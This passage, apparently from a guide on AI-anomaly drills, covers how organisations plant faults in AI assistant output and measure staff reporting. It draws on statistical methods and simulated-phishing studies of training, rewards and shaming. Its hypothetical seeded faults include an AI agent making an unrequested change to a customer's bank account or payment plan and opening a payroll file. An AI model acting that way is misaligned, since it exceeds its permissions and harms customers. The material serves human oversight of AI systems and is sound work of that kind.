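The drill produced 78 observations of whether people report but only one of how long escalation takes. A different manager or a quieter service desk might have halved the 3 hours 10 minutes. The insurer therefore needs several drills to learn its typical time, and it has to count those in which the report never reached the manager. Suppose that in five drills the manager heard after 40 minutes, 1 hour 30 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes, and in the other two had heard nothing when the drill ended after six hours. The median of all five is 3 hours 10 minutes. Leaving out the two drills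 in which escalation failed would lower the median to 1 hour 30 minutes and make the organisation look faster than it is.

### People who never report

The same problem affects individual reporting times. Jayatilaka and colleagues list "time taken to report" among the standard phishing measures and define it as an average, which can include only people who reported. At the insurer, the median time for the 18 employees who reported might be 40 minutes. A manager who saw only that figure could conclude that a typical employee reports within an hour, even though 60 of the 78 did not report at all.

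Medical researchers often face this problem, because many patients in a cancer trial have not relapsed when it ends. Their time to relapse is unknown, but it is longer than the time they were observed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains how the Kaplan–Meier method uses these patients' data for as long as they remain under observation. The resulting survival curve, *S*(*t*), gives the estimated share of people who have not yet had the event by time *t*. In a drill the event is a report, so a steep fall in the curve means that many people reported within a short time.

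Each employee's time to escalation is counted from when they open the summary. Most of the insurer's staff opened it before 11:00, so the team could observe them for at least four hours. Ten people who never reported opened it between 13:00 and 14:00, so the team could observe them for only one to two hours before the drill ended.

| Time since opening | Under observation, no report yet | Reports in this period | Share with no report by the end |
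|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 minutes | 78 | 8 | 70/78 = 90% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 70 | 4 | 90% × 66/70 = 85% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 66 | 0 | 85% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 56 | 6 | 85% × 50/56 = 76% |

In each period, the method multiplies the previous share of people who had not reported by the fraction of those still under observation who did not report in that period. The ten latecomers count in the first three rows, then drop out of the denominator. By four hours, an estimated 24 percent of staff had reported, slightly more than the plain 23 percent, because the method accounts for the latecomers having less time to respond.

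The median reporting time is the point at which *S*(*t*) falls to 50 percent. The insurer's curve never falls below 76 percent, so it has no median. An analyst can instead state that 10 percent of staff had reported within half an hour, 15 percent within an hour and 24 percent within four hours. The curves from two drills can be compared with the logrank test, which checks whether reports came at different rates over the whole period.

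The method is valid only if people who leave observation early are as likely to report later as those who stay. That assumption seems reasonable when the cause is a late shift. It would fail if a rumor spread at 11:00 that the line was a drill, because the first people to hear it would probably be those already discussing the anomaly. The simplest remedy is to analyse only what happened before the rumor.

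### Telling faults from ordinary output

A high report rate can be misleading, because someone who reports everything will report every seeded anomaly too. Organisers therefore also need to know how often staff report normal output. Jayatilaka and colleagues make the same point about phishing tests, which can't measure false reports unless they include legitimate emails.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness. The theory assumes that each output gives the reader some level of suspicion, usually higher for faulty output, and that the reader reports it when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. The ability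 to discriminate is:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-report rate)

The hit rate is the share of seeded anomalies that people report, and the false-report rate is the share of ordinary outputs that they report. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates this.

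Suppose an organisation has two offices.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-report rate | 5% | 30% |
| *d*′ | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.90 | 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 |
| Expected hit rate if 5% of ordinary outputs drew reports | 60% | 39% |
| Expected hit rate if 30% of ordinary outputs drew reports | 92% | 80% |

The south office has a higher report rate because its staff report more of both faulty and sound output. They are worse than the north office's staff at telling the two apart. If the north office's staff were equally ready to report, they would catch about 92 percent of the anomalies.

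That doesn't make the south office's behavior wrong. If ten outputs in every 1,000 are faulty, the north office will report six of them and about 50 sound ones, while the south office will report eight and 297 sound ones. Whether catching two more faults justifies nearly 250 more false reports depends on the harm from a missed fault and the time it takes to check a report. False reports matter much less when checking them takes little effort. In *Phishing in Organizations*, staff reported 7,191 emails from outside the exercise, and software sorted them so well that people had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, or about 1.5 a day. Few organizations will have an equally good filter for odd behavior by an AI assistant.

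The share of reports that turn out to be false depends heavily on how many anomalies the organisers plant. In that phishing study, the average accuracy of reports was 68 percent. But of the 7,191 reported emails that came from outside the exercise, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18 percent were malicious. The average was probably higher largely because reports of simulated phishing emails counted as correct. Dividing the number of false reports by the number of ordinary outputs avoids this distortion.

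The insurer's summary contained eight genuine items, so its 78 readers had 624 opportunities to make a false report. If they made six, the false-report rate is about 1 percent, and with a hit rate of 23 percent *d*′ is about 1.6. This comparison makes the readers look better than a fairer one would, because most of the genuine items looked nothing like an unrequested change to a bank account. A fairer comparison would include an account change that the customer really had requested. Someone should also verify the genuine items beforehand, because a report counted as false may describe a real error, and finding that error would be more valuable than measuring the rate.

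When people make no false reports or catch every anomaly, *z* is undefined. The usual correction replaces zero false reports with half a report, so 0 in 624 becomes 0.5 ÷ 624, and subtracts half a hit from a perfect score.

Reluctance to report can lower *d*′ even when people are good at spotting anomalies. Suppose staff notice 80 percent of anomalies and wrongly suspect 10 percent of ordinary outputs, which gives a *d*′ of 2.12. If fear of blame then stops half of all reports, the report rates are 40 and 5 percent and *d*′ falls to 1.39, although staff spot anomalies just as well as before. Organisers should therefore also use the debrief forms to calculate *d*′ from the outputs staff suspected, and compare the two results.

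### One reader or many

Whether a report rate is high enough depends on how many people see the output. If each person has a 5 percent chance of reporting an anomaly, and 60 people see it and act independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the anomaly appears in a private conversation with one employee, the chance is 5 percent.

If a fault recurs in separate conversations, somebody will probably report it eventually, but at a 5 percent report rate the first report takes an average of 20 encounters (1 ÷ 0.05). By then, 19 people may already have acted on the output. A fault that occurs only once, such as an agent opening a single payroll file, gives people no later opportunity to notice and report it.

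*Phishing in Organizations* estimates that a phishing campaign targeting 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, with at least one arriving within five minutes "with high probability". That seems somewhat optimistic at the lower end. About 10 percent of reports in the study arrived within five minutes, so the chance of at least one report that early would be only 57 percent with eight reports (1 − 0.9⁸) and 93 percent with 25. Half an hour is a safer expectation. At least 30 percent of reports had arrived by then, which makes the chance 94 percent even with eight reports.

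The researchers sent their simulated emails at random times, not to thousands of people at once, so they could only estimate how quickly staff would report a mass campaign. Their estimate does not show whether people hold back, as participants in the smoke experiment did, when they know colleagues have received the same email. If that knowledge cut each person's chance of reporting from 5 to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report from 60 people would fall from 95 to 45 percent.

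Organisers should report results for shared output and private conversations separately. For shared output, they should report whether anyone raised the fault and how soon. The insurer needed one report and had 18, so its report rate is no cause for concern on mornings like that. For private conversations, the individual report rate matters most, and at 23 percent, staff would fail to report about three faults in four. The insurer can learn little about those conversations from its drill, because people may behave differently when nobody else can see the fault.

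### How many people a comparison needs

Managers will want to know whether things have improved since the last drill. The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per group. All of them have to open the output, so if only 65 percent of recipients do, an organisation needs to send it to about 450 people per group.

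The insurer can't do this because, with 78 people exposed each time, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 23 percent to about 44 percent. A rise to 30 percent would be welcome, but it could be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that people respond independently. When colleagues influence each other, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each team and ρ measures how alike its members' results are, from 0 to 1. With teams of ten and a modest ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises a required sample of 290 people to about 420.

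A smaller organisation can pool results from several drills, but it learns less about staff in general from four drills with the same 78 people than from one drill with 312 different people. It may do better to concentrate on timing. If a report takes more than two hours to get from triage to the manager, the delay is worth fixing even without a significance test.

### Gaming the measures

When people know they are judged by a number, some will improve the number without improving the response. At San Francisco International Airport, officials responsible for screening helped screeners pass secret tests by government inspectors. *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), from the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, confirmed that staff followed the testers on surveillance cameras and on foot between August 2003 and May 2004.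 Staff then gave the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints before the testers arrived.

Managers had a plausible reason for the practice. After a serious breach had forced the evacuation of a terminal, and a news organisation had run its own unauthorised tests, they wanted the control room to follow events closely so that it could respond quickly. Contractors and government managers later disagreed about who had ordered the warnings. The warnings ended when a control room employee refused to pass on the descriptions, although supervisors were still told when a test was beginning until January 2005. The watchdog pointed out that such warnings can hide a need for more training, staff or equipment.

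In the second case, an internal email at the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees US airport screening, explained how a secret test would work and described the testers' appearance, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The agency's former head called the email a mistake and denied any intent to alert screeners, but the inspector general disputed this.

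An AI drill would be even easier to spoil, because a team leader who knows the date needs only to suggest that everyone read this morning's summary carefully. The main protection is keeping the control team small, but the data can also reveal that a drill was spoiled. Reports from people who never opened the file suggest that word has spread, though a colleague may have warned them in good faith. A drill report rate that doubles while reports of real faults stay flat is also worth investigating.

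Each measure also has its own loophole, and a second measure can usually close it.

| How to improve the figure | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Report everything, to raise the report rate | The false-report rate |
| Open fewer summaries, so that only careful readers count as exposed | The exposure rate |
| Forward every report to the manager, to shorten time to escalation | The number of trivial reports the manager receives |
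| Leave failed drills out of the average time | The number of drills that ended without escalation |
| Plant easier anomalies each year | Detection rates for the same anomalies in a pilot group |

For this reason, a single overall score is risky. A better report rate could conceal a slower escalation. Jayatilaka and colleagues suggest such a score for senior executives, who often lack time to study every measure, but the insurer's four figures would fit on one line: 65 percent exposed, 38 percent noticed, 23 percent reported, and 3 hours 10 minutes to the manager.

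### Unequal difficulty between rounds

A change in report rate between two drills may reflect the choice of anomalies more than a change in the staff. Suppose 40 percent of people would report a wrong figure and 20 percent would report an unrequested action. An organization that plants the wrong figure in spring and the unrequested action in autumn will see its report rate halve, even if nobody's behavior has changed.

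Difficulty ratings can help roughly match the anomalies, but a crossover design is more dependable. In spring, half the staff, chosen at random, see the wrong figure and the other half see the unrequested action. In autumn they swap. If nothing has changed, both rounds average 30 percent. If staff have improved, the rate should rise for both anomalies. The control team should alter the details in autumn, because people will remember the spring version or have heard about it from colleagues.

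Dissanayake and colleagues used this kind of design in their coding study. Participants fixed more silent defects in round two. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set can't by itself explain this gain. The improvement remained significant after they adjusted for the task (p = .009), but the design can't separate the effect of practice from that of the feedback between rounds.

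### The limits of individual scores

Nine seeded errors a year were too few to grade an individual doctor. That estimate came from the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how the reliability of a score, *r*, changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula closely matched real results from airport screeners. They put the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 at about 100, which by the formula implies a reliability of about 0.02 for one planted threat and 0.09 for four. After four drills, more than 90 percent of the variation between people's scores would therefore be due to chance. Averaged over the whole study, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 threats per screener and 0.9 took 481. Office staff may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, which would make their scores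 more reliable, but hardly enough to make a score based on four drills dependable.

The coding study suggests the same thing on a small scale. Of the 35 participants with two usable silent defects, 16 caught only one. The published totals imply that six caught both and 13 caught neither. If each person's two results were unrelated, we would expect about 18 to catch one, five to catch both and 12 to catch neither. Catching the first defect was therefore a weak predictor of catching the second, even though more skilled programmers did better on average.

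False reports are also a poor basis for judging individuals. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 22 percent of the employees who reported emails were wrong every time, but most of that 22 percent had reported only one email.

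## What simulated-phishing research shows about repeated testing

Nobody appears to have measured whether regular drills make staff more vigilant about AI anomalies, but researchers have followed tens of thousands of employees through repeated phishing tests.

In a simulated-phishing campaign, each fake email contains a link unique to its recipient, so software can record who clicks. Many employers also record who types a password into the fake website and who reports the email. People who click usually land on a training page that explains the email was a test and points out the signs they missed. Researchers call this embedded training because the lesson comes at the moment of the mistake, so people who don't click don't see it. The next email arrives about a month later.

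### Trials of the training page

In the 15-month experiment in *Phishing in Organizations*, training pages seemed to make employees more susceptible to phishing. The company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees, who were randomly assigned to either see or not see a training page if they fell for one. Employees assigned to see the page clicked on about 6.1 percent of the emails, compared with 5.2 percent for the others. They also took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other group.

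A survey afterwards suggested a reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 invited employees completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported a small benefit from training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to five groups. After a click, four groups saw different training pages and the fifth saw only an error message. Averaged over the ten emails, about 14 percent of the error-message group clicked, compared with about 12 percent of the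 others, a statistically significant difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2 percent of recipients clicked on a warning about their Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on a notice about vacation policy.

Few people read the training pages. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson were later 19 percent less likely to fail than those who did not, but they may simply have been more diligent. Ho and colleagues doubt that diligence is the whole explanation, because people who completed a static page did no better afterwards. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since answering every question in a quiz takes more commitment than scrolling to the bottom of a page.

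Lessons before the test may not help much either. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm to video lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training until the study ended. Each person then received one fake email. Among trained employees, 10.5 percent clicked and 9.7 percent reported the email, compared with 9.8 and 8.9 percent of untrained employees. Neither difference was statistically significant.

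However, the untrained group had only 462 people, so the results are compatible with anything from a two-point fall in reporting to a rise of more than three points, and with a reduction in clicks as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. An earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), announced that interactive training increased reporting by 37 percent. At that stage Rozema and Davis had about 4,000 participants. In the full study the increase was 11 percent and could easily have been due to chance. Promising early results from an AI drill programme could shrink in the same way.

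### Whether one mistake leads to another

People who click on one simulated phishing email are more likely to click on the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a large university ran with 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. They clicked on 12.47 percent of the emails and reported 5.62 percent. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not.

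This gap has two likely explanations. People who click and then see a friendly training page may learn that clicking is harmless, or some people may always click more, perhaps because their jobs are more hectic. Hydari and colleagues used several statistical models to try to tell these explanations apart.

| What the model adjusts for, besides the next email | Estimated effect of a click on the chance of clicking next time |
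|---|---|
| Nothing | +11.6 percentage points |
| Each person's record so far | +9.8 points |
| Lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

The researchers adjusted for each person's record by giving clicks from people who had often clicked before less weight than clicks from people with clean records, so that past behavior no longer predicted who clicked. They adjusted for lasting differences between people using each person's response to their first test, job status, department and number of tests received. The model in the third row also included a separate underlying tendency to click for each person.

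The combined model left out that personal tendency because standard software cannot include it alongside the weights, so some lasting differences between people probably still affect its estimate. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 7.1 points as a plausible upper bound and 1.4 as a conservative lower bound. Both figures come from imperfect models, so the true effect could lie outside that range.

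Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who people are rather than the effect of an earlier click. That conclusion follows from the lower estimate of the effect, which is only 12 percent of the unadjusted 11.6 points. The upper estimate is 61 percent, which would make the earlier click the larger cause.

Neither estimate shows whether the training page helped, because everyone who clicked saw it. If the university had shown no page, people might have clicked even more often the next time. The results therefore don't contradict the small benefit at UC San Diego Health, where the study compared people who saw a lesson after clicking with people who saw an error message.

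The effect of a click also depended on the next email. It was about 4 points when the two emails shared no persuasion techniques, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11 points when they used the same ones. The effect almost vanished after training pages that addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and also urged people to report. But this was not a fair test of the pages, because they were not assigned at random. Each email had its own page, and the pages about emotions only followed emails that appealed to curiosity, after which repeat clicking was less common anyway.

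### Studies that report improvement

Other researchers are more optimistic. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in a European group for 12 months. Each person received up to ten fake emails, and anyone who fell for one had to take a short course. The share of emails that fooled people dropped from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter.

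Every employee was in the same programme, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. The 31 emails also varied widely in difficulty, with one fooling 36 percent of its recipients and two fooling nobody. The monthly rate could have fallen partly because emails that were easier to spot went out later in the year.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of those who fell for one email did not fall for another, and conclude that feedback made people 70 percent less likely to repeat a mistake. But we would expect a similar figure if nobody had learned anything. If everyone had a constant 5.1 percent chance (the study's average rate) of falling for each of ten emails, 78 percent of the people who fell for at least one would fall for exactly one.

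In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, Gamisch and Pöhn (2023) tested staff at a small IT firm twice, with training in between. The share who entered their data fell from 17 to 5 percent, and the number who alerted the support team rose from nine to 19. Of those 19, ten had been assigned to a live online session and only three to a group that received a circular by email. The result is promising but tentative, because each group had only about 28 people.

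Even in the circular group, only 7 percent entered their data in the second test, although staff had received a similar circular about six months before the first test. The second email may have been easier to spot. The first test may also have put people on their guard, especially since the firm had presented the results at its monthly meetings.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, which had an untrained group, provides better evidence for such a reminder effect. Its 4,554 participants received three fake emails over six weeks. Those who saw a training page after a mistake did better later, but a simple notice that warned of consequences and taught nothing worked at least as well. The researchers conclude that the reminder helped people, not the lesson. Sending the training material the next day worked as well as showing it immediately, so an AI drill probably loses little if its debrief waits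 until the end of the day.

### Why the results disagree

The most encouraging results come from studies without an untrained group.

| Study | People and duration | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phishing in Organizations* | 14,733 over 15 months | Training page or none, at random | More clicks with the page |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 over eight months | Training page or error message, at random | 1.7 points fewer clicks with the page |
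| Rozema and Davis | 12,511, one email each | Training beforehand or none, at random | No significant difference |
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | 4,554 over six weeks | Training page, warning or neither | Both helped |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 over nearly four years | Statistical adjustment | A click raised the risk of another |
| Tóth and colleagues | More than 1,300 over 12 months | Same companies over time | Unsafe actions halved |
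| Gamisch and Pöhn | About 83, two emails | Before and after training | Fewer mistakes, more reports |

A lower click rate can look like success when the phishing test was just easier, and the same can happen with results from AI drills. At the financial technology firm, the click rate was 7 percent for emails rated easy to detect on the NIST Phish Scale and 15 percent for those rated hard. This difference supports using the scale to compare phishing tests, but it doesn't validate the adaptation for AI output proposed earlier.

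Studies also measure different outcomes. Much of the earlier favorable evidence comes from laboratories, where volunteers took quizzes or sorted emails after training. In one study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than most hospital employees did. A poorly chosen measure can also make staff appear to get worse. At UC San Diego Health, the share of people who had ever clicked rose from 10 percent after one month to 56 percent after eight, but this is a running total, so it can't fall even if people start clicking less often.

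Short studies may measure a benefit before it fades. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's scores on security quizzes had returned to their old level four or five months after training, and another study in which the gain disappeared after one month.

None of these studies properly isolates the effect of repeated testing. In the randomised trials of training pages, every group received the fake emails, so the trials measured what a page adds to a test. Perhaps the closest comparison comes from Tóth and colleagues, who found that during hiring periods, new employees were less than 10 percent of the workforce but made about 25 percent of the mistakes. That makes them at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for a test. They had received fewer tests, but they were also unfamiliar with what normal company email looked like.

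### Staff as detectors

The evidence for relying on staff to report phishing is stronger than the evidence for training pages. In *Phishing in Organizations*, at least 30 percent of reports arrived within half an hour, and Rozema and Davis found a median reporting time of 21 minutes. Nine of the 17 emails that drew both reports and clicks were reported before anyone clicked. The lead was typically about half an hour, so a security team would have to act quickly to benefit from it.

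One report can expose a much larger attack. During the last five months of the 15-month study, employees filed 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails, about 31 per report. IT staff overruled the software that sorted the reports only 50 times in 15 months.

Staff kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, an encouraging sign that repeated drills may not tire people out. However, only 4,260 of the 14,733 participants (29 percent) ever used the reporting button. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22 percent of the fake emails, while employees who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop software, reported under 8 percent. At the university, people who had reported one test reported the next 43 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. An organisation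 that depends on a small group of keen reporters may lose much of its protection when they are on holiday, or when a faulty AI assistant is in a department where none of them work.

### Applying the lessons to AI drills

The phishing trials mostly did not measure whether repeated drilling increases reporting, so the clearest lesson for AI drills is to keep a comparison group. A large organisation could randomly assign half of its teams to start drills in January and the other half to start in July, when everyone would encounter the same seeded anomaly. If the teams with six months of practice reported it more often, repeated drilling would be the likely reason.

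Debriefs should reach everybody, including people who did nothing wrong. About 10 percent of recipients failed a typical test at UC San Diego Health. The other 90 percent saw no lesson that month, yet many of them failed a later test. The debrief should also explain that the organisation planted the error and that no safety system had caught a real one. Otherwise some staff may feel protected, as some people who saw the phishing page apparently did.

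When a genuine report arrives, the response team should search the AI system's logs for similar outputs, just as the researchers searched for similar emails. If an assistant has ignored refunds in one spreadsheet, it may have done so in 30 others. This requires the organisation to keep searchable logs.

Other findings transfer less well, because an AI anomaly differs from a phishing email in several ways.

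| | Phishing email | AI anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outsider | A tool the employer provides |
| Reach | Often many people | Possibly one person |
| Reporting channel | Often a button | Often nothing obvious |
| Checking a report | Software can inspect links and attachments | May require someone who knows the work |
| If people ignore it | Usually no harm | The harm may already have happened |

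Staff are very useful against phishing because the first report comes quickly, but that speed is weak evidence about faults that only one person sees, such as a wrong figure in a private conversation.

Phishing training also teaches the wrong checks for noticing anomalous AI behavior. At the industrial firm in *When technology is not enough*, staff looked at the sender's name, hovered over links and considered whether they had expected the email. An AI assistant's summary passes these checks because it comes from the right source at the expected time. Staff have to examine the content instead, which takes longer and requires knowledge of the work. Trust in the source may make this harder. Tóth and colleagues found that fake emails that seemed to come from inside the company succeeded slightly more often than others.

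Ignoring anomalous AI behavior also has a different effect from ignoring a phishing email. At the university, people neither clicked nor reported in at least 82 percent of cases. That is usually safe for the recipient, since most phishing does no harm until somebody responds, so a low click rate can reassure a security manager even if few people report. But when an AI agent has changed a customer's payment plan, the change remains until somebody reverses it. An AI drill has no equally reassuring measure, so its organisers should count silence as a failure of the safeguard.

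Finally, phishing researchers usually study organisations that already have a reporting channel. Before the 15-month experiment began, the company added its reporting button to the email program and advertised it in the internal news. An organisation without a channel for reporting AI problems should set one up and announce it before the first drill. Otherwise, a low report rate may only show that people had nowhere to send a report.

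## Rewarding reports and punishing failures

After a drill, managers have to decide how to treat the people who reported the seeded anomaly and those who missed it. Any response may change what both groups do when a real fault appears, and not always as managers intend.

| Response | Behavior it aims to change | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | People who reported once do so again | The thanks seem hollow if nobody fixes the fault |
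| Feedback on the report | Staff learn which oddities matter | A curt "no fault found" discourages the next doubtful report |
| Public recognition | Colleagues copy the person who reported | People report harmless output to be noticed |
| Prizes | Staff look for faults and report them fast | Indiscriminate reporting, or silence towards colleagues who are competing |
| Extra training | People who missed the fault check more carefully | Staff see it as a punishment and hide mistakes |
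| Warnings | People take checking seriously | People who have already acted on bad output keep quiet |
| Discipline | Careless approvals stop | Hidden mistakes, or a switch to AI tools that nobody monitors |

Most of these claims are predictions, because the available evidence comes from phishing. Clicking on a phishing email resembles acting on an AI system's faulty output, and reporting is much the same in both cases. A measure that reduces clicking may not increase reporting, and may even reduce it.

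### A trial of chocolate and warnings

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* is the largest experiment on rewards and warnings. It randomly divided participants from a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees into nine groups of about 500. After a mistake, people saw a training page at once, received a link to it the next morning, or got no training. Within each of these three arrangements, one group could earn a reward, one received warnings, and one got neither.

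The reward groups learned at the start that they would receive a small gift for correctly reporting phishing, which turned out to be a box of chocolate. In the warning groups, anyone who entered login details on a fake website got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second mistake would lead to compulsory online training. Those who made a second mistake had a week to complete the training, and their manager checked that they did.

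The counts below, worked out from the paper's percentages, cover people who fell for at least one of the three fake emails.

| What people received after a mistake | People who fell at least once | Fell for two or three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 40 (31%) |
| Warning | 136 | 21 (15%) |
| Immediate training page | 151 | 33 (22%) |
| Link to training the next morning | 146 | 20 (14%) |
| Immediate training page and warning | 143 | 20 (14%) |

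Repeat mistakes were half as common among people who got the warning as among people who got nothing. But the warning both told people about their mistake and threatened them, while the people who got nothing never learned that they had made one. The email with a training link, sent the next morning, also told people about their mistake but made no threat, and it worked about as well. That group may still have felt some pressure, because supervisors were supposed to make sure that people completed the training. Still, being told about the mistake may explain most of the benefit.

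Compulsory training made no significant difference to people who had failed twice, but the numbers were so small that a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Two of the 21 repeat failers in the warning-only group fell for all three emails, compared with ten of the 40 in the group that received nothing.

The chocolate did not significantly increase the number of reports or make them more accurate. Only a few of the 25 employees interviewed remembered the offer, so it can hardly have motivated the rest. Almost all said that such a reward would not influence them. One objected, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing". The researchers acknowledge that a better prize, such as money, might have worked.

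Several interviewees who had fallen for the emails knew the usual signs of phishing but were rushing through a full inbox, and threatening or teaching such people doesn't give them more time.

The paper doesn't report whether the warnings affected reporting, which is the most important missing result for an organisation that relies on reports of AI misbehavior. Warned employees may have become more careful, more secretive, or both.

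### Scoring accurate and inaccurate reports

Penalties can also apply to the reports themselves. In *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification*, Jensen, Wright and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with a prototype reporting system in a simulated workplace. They found that publicly crediting people for their reports, with both rewards and punishments, gave the best balance between accuracy and widespread reporting, but noted that displaying incentives publicly could lead to more false alarms.

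In Jensen and colleagues' punishment-only condition, a correct report earned nothing and an incorrect one brought a penalty. Nobody in that condition was penalised for being fooled, so its results are not evidence for punishing people who fall for a test.

The result is evidence against thanking people for false reports, since penalties seem to help keep reports accurate. But a penalty in a simulated workplace can't damage anyone's career, and a false report about an AI system often does little harm compared with a missed fault. The north office in the earlier example reported six of ten faulty outputs and about 50 sound ones. If each check took ten minutes and a penalty prevented 40 of the false reports and two of the correct ones, the organisation would save less than seven hours and miss two more faults. The time saved would not justify the penalty if one of those faults were an altered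 payment.

A contest at the University of Central Florida, described in *Phish Derby* (2022), took a gentler approach. In October 2020, 101 employees volunteered to look for six difficult fake emails. Everyone started with ten points and lost one for each email they failed to report within four hours, but only three quarters of a point if they fell for it and then reported it. Those who finished with at least six points won gift cards worth $5 to $10.

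Participants most often reported four of the six emails, and their comments were overwhelmingly positive. One said they would normally delete such emails but felt they should report more during the contest. The contest had no comparison group, and its volunteers knew the emails were coming, so it can't show that prizes increase reporting in ordinary work. It also gave little credit for reporting an email after falling for it. Someone who did this for all six would have finished with 5.5 points and no prize.

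The evidence for thanking people who report is somewhat better, though it comes from an imperfect comparison. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that employees who were thanked later reported more. According to KnowBe4's *Phish Alert Button (PAB) Gamification Overview*, its reporting button automatically replies "Congratulations!" for a simulated email and "Nice Catch" for a real one, and can show a leaderboard. An AI drill that is still running shouldn't send a distinct reply for simulated anomalies, because that would reveal the drill.

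### Shame and support

Jensen and colleagues note that 15 percent of respondents to a 2020 survey of UK businesses said they named and shamed employees who failed phishing tests.

For *Shame in Cyber Security*, Renaud, Searle and Dupuis asked people who had accidentally caused a security incident at work how they felt and how their employer responded. Renaud (2021) describes two groups in *Why companies shouldn't shame employees who fall for hacking scams*. Managers had yelled at people in the first group, embarrassed them in front of colleagues or stopped trusting them. One woman's employer sent the phishing email she had fallen for to the whole company, with her name visible, as a warning to others. People in the second group received support and instructions for repairing the damage. They said their relationship with their employer was stronger and that they wanted to do better.

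Renaud explains the difference in terms of guilt and shame. People who feel guilty focus on the mistake, so they can accept responsibility and put it right, while people who feel ashamed feel rejected as a person and tend to withdraw or get angry. This seems plausible, but the researchers did not ask about later misbehavior in the survey because they expected people to hide it. The survey also can't show how many people stopped reporting. The evidence that shaming hurts people and damages their trust in their employer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces reporting.

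### The argument over sanctions

There are reasonable arguments for giving failures consequences. One careless approval can harm customers, and staff who check their work may resent colleagues who never do. The security team at the university Hydari and colleagues studied wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly training page can teach people that clicking is safe. They estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 8.0 percentage points among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page, and by 6.9 points among those who mostly closed it within 10 seconds.

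That gap is small, and people decided for themselves how long to read. The university imposed no penalties, so the study can't show whether penalties work. If repeat clicking mostly reflects lasting differences in people and their jobs, as Hydari and colleagues conclude, penalties may fall hardest on the people who get the most email. None of the large field studies from 2025 and 2026 compared staff who faced penalties with staff who did not.

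In *Phishing attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that nobody can spot every phishing email, so punishing people for clicking on one their employer sent "starts to resemble entrapment". It adds that threats don't change the reasons people click, such as stress, and that employees who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes. It recommends counting reports as well as clicks, because an organisation that seems to value having no problems encourages employees to stay silent. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC goes further in its 2025 principles on security culture, which say that employers should never punish innocent mistakes.

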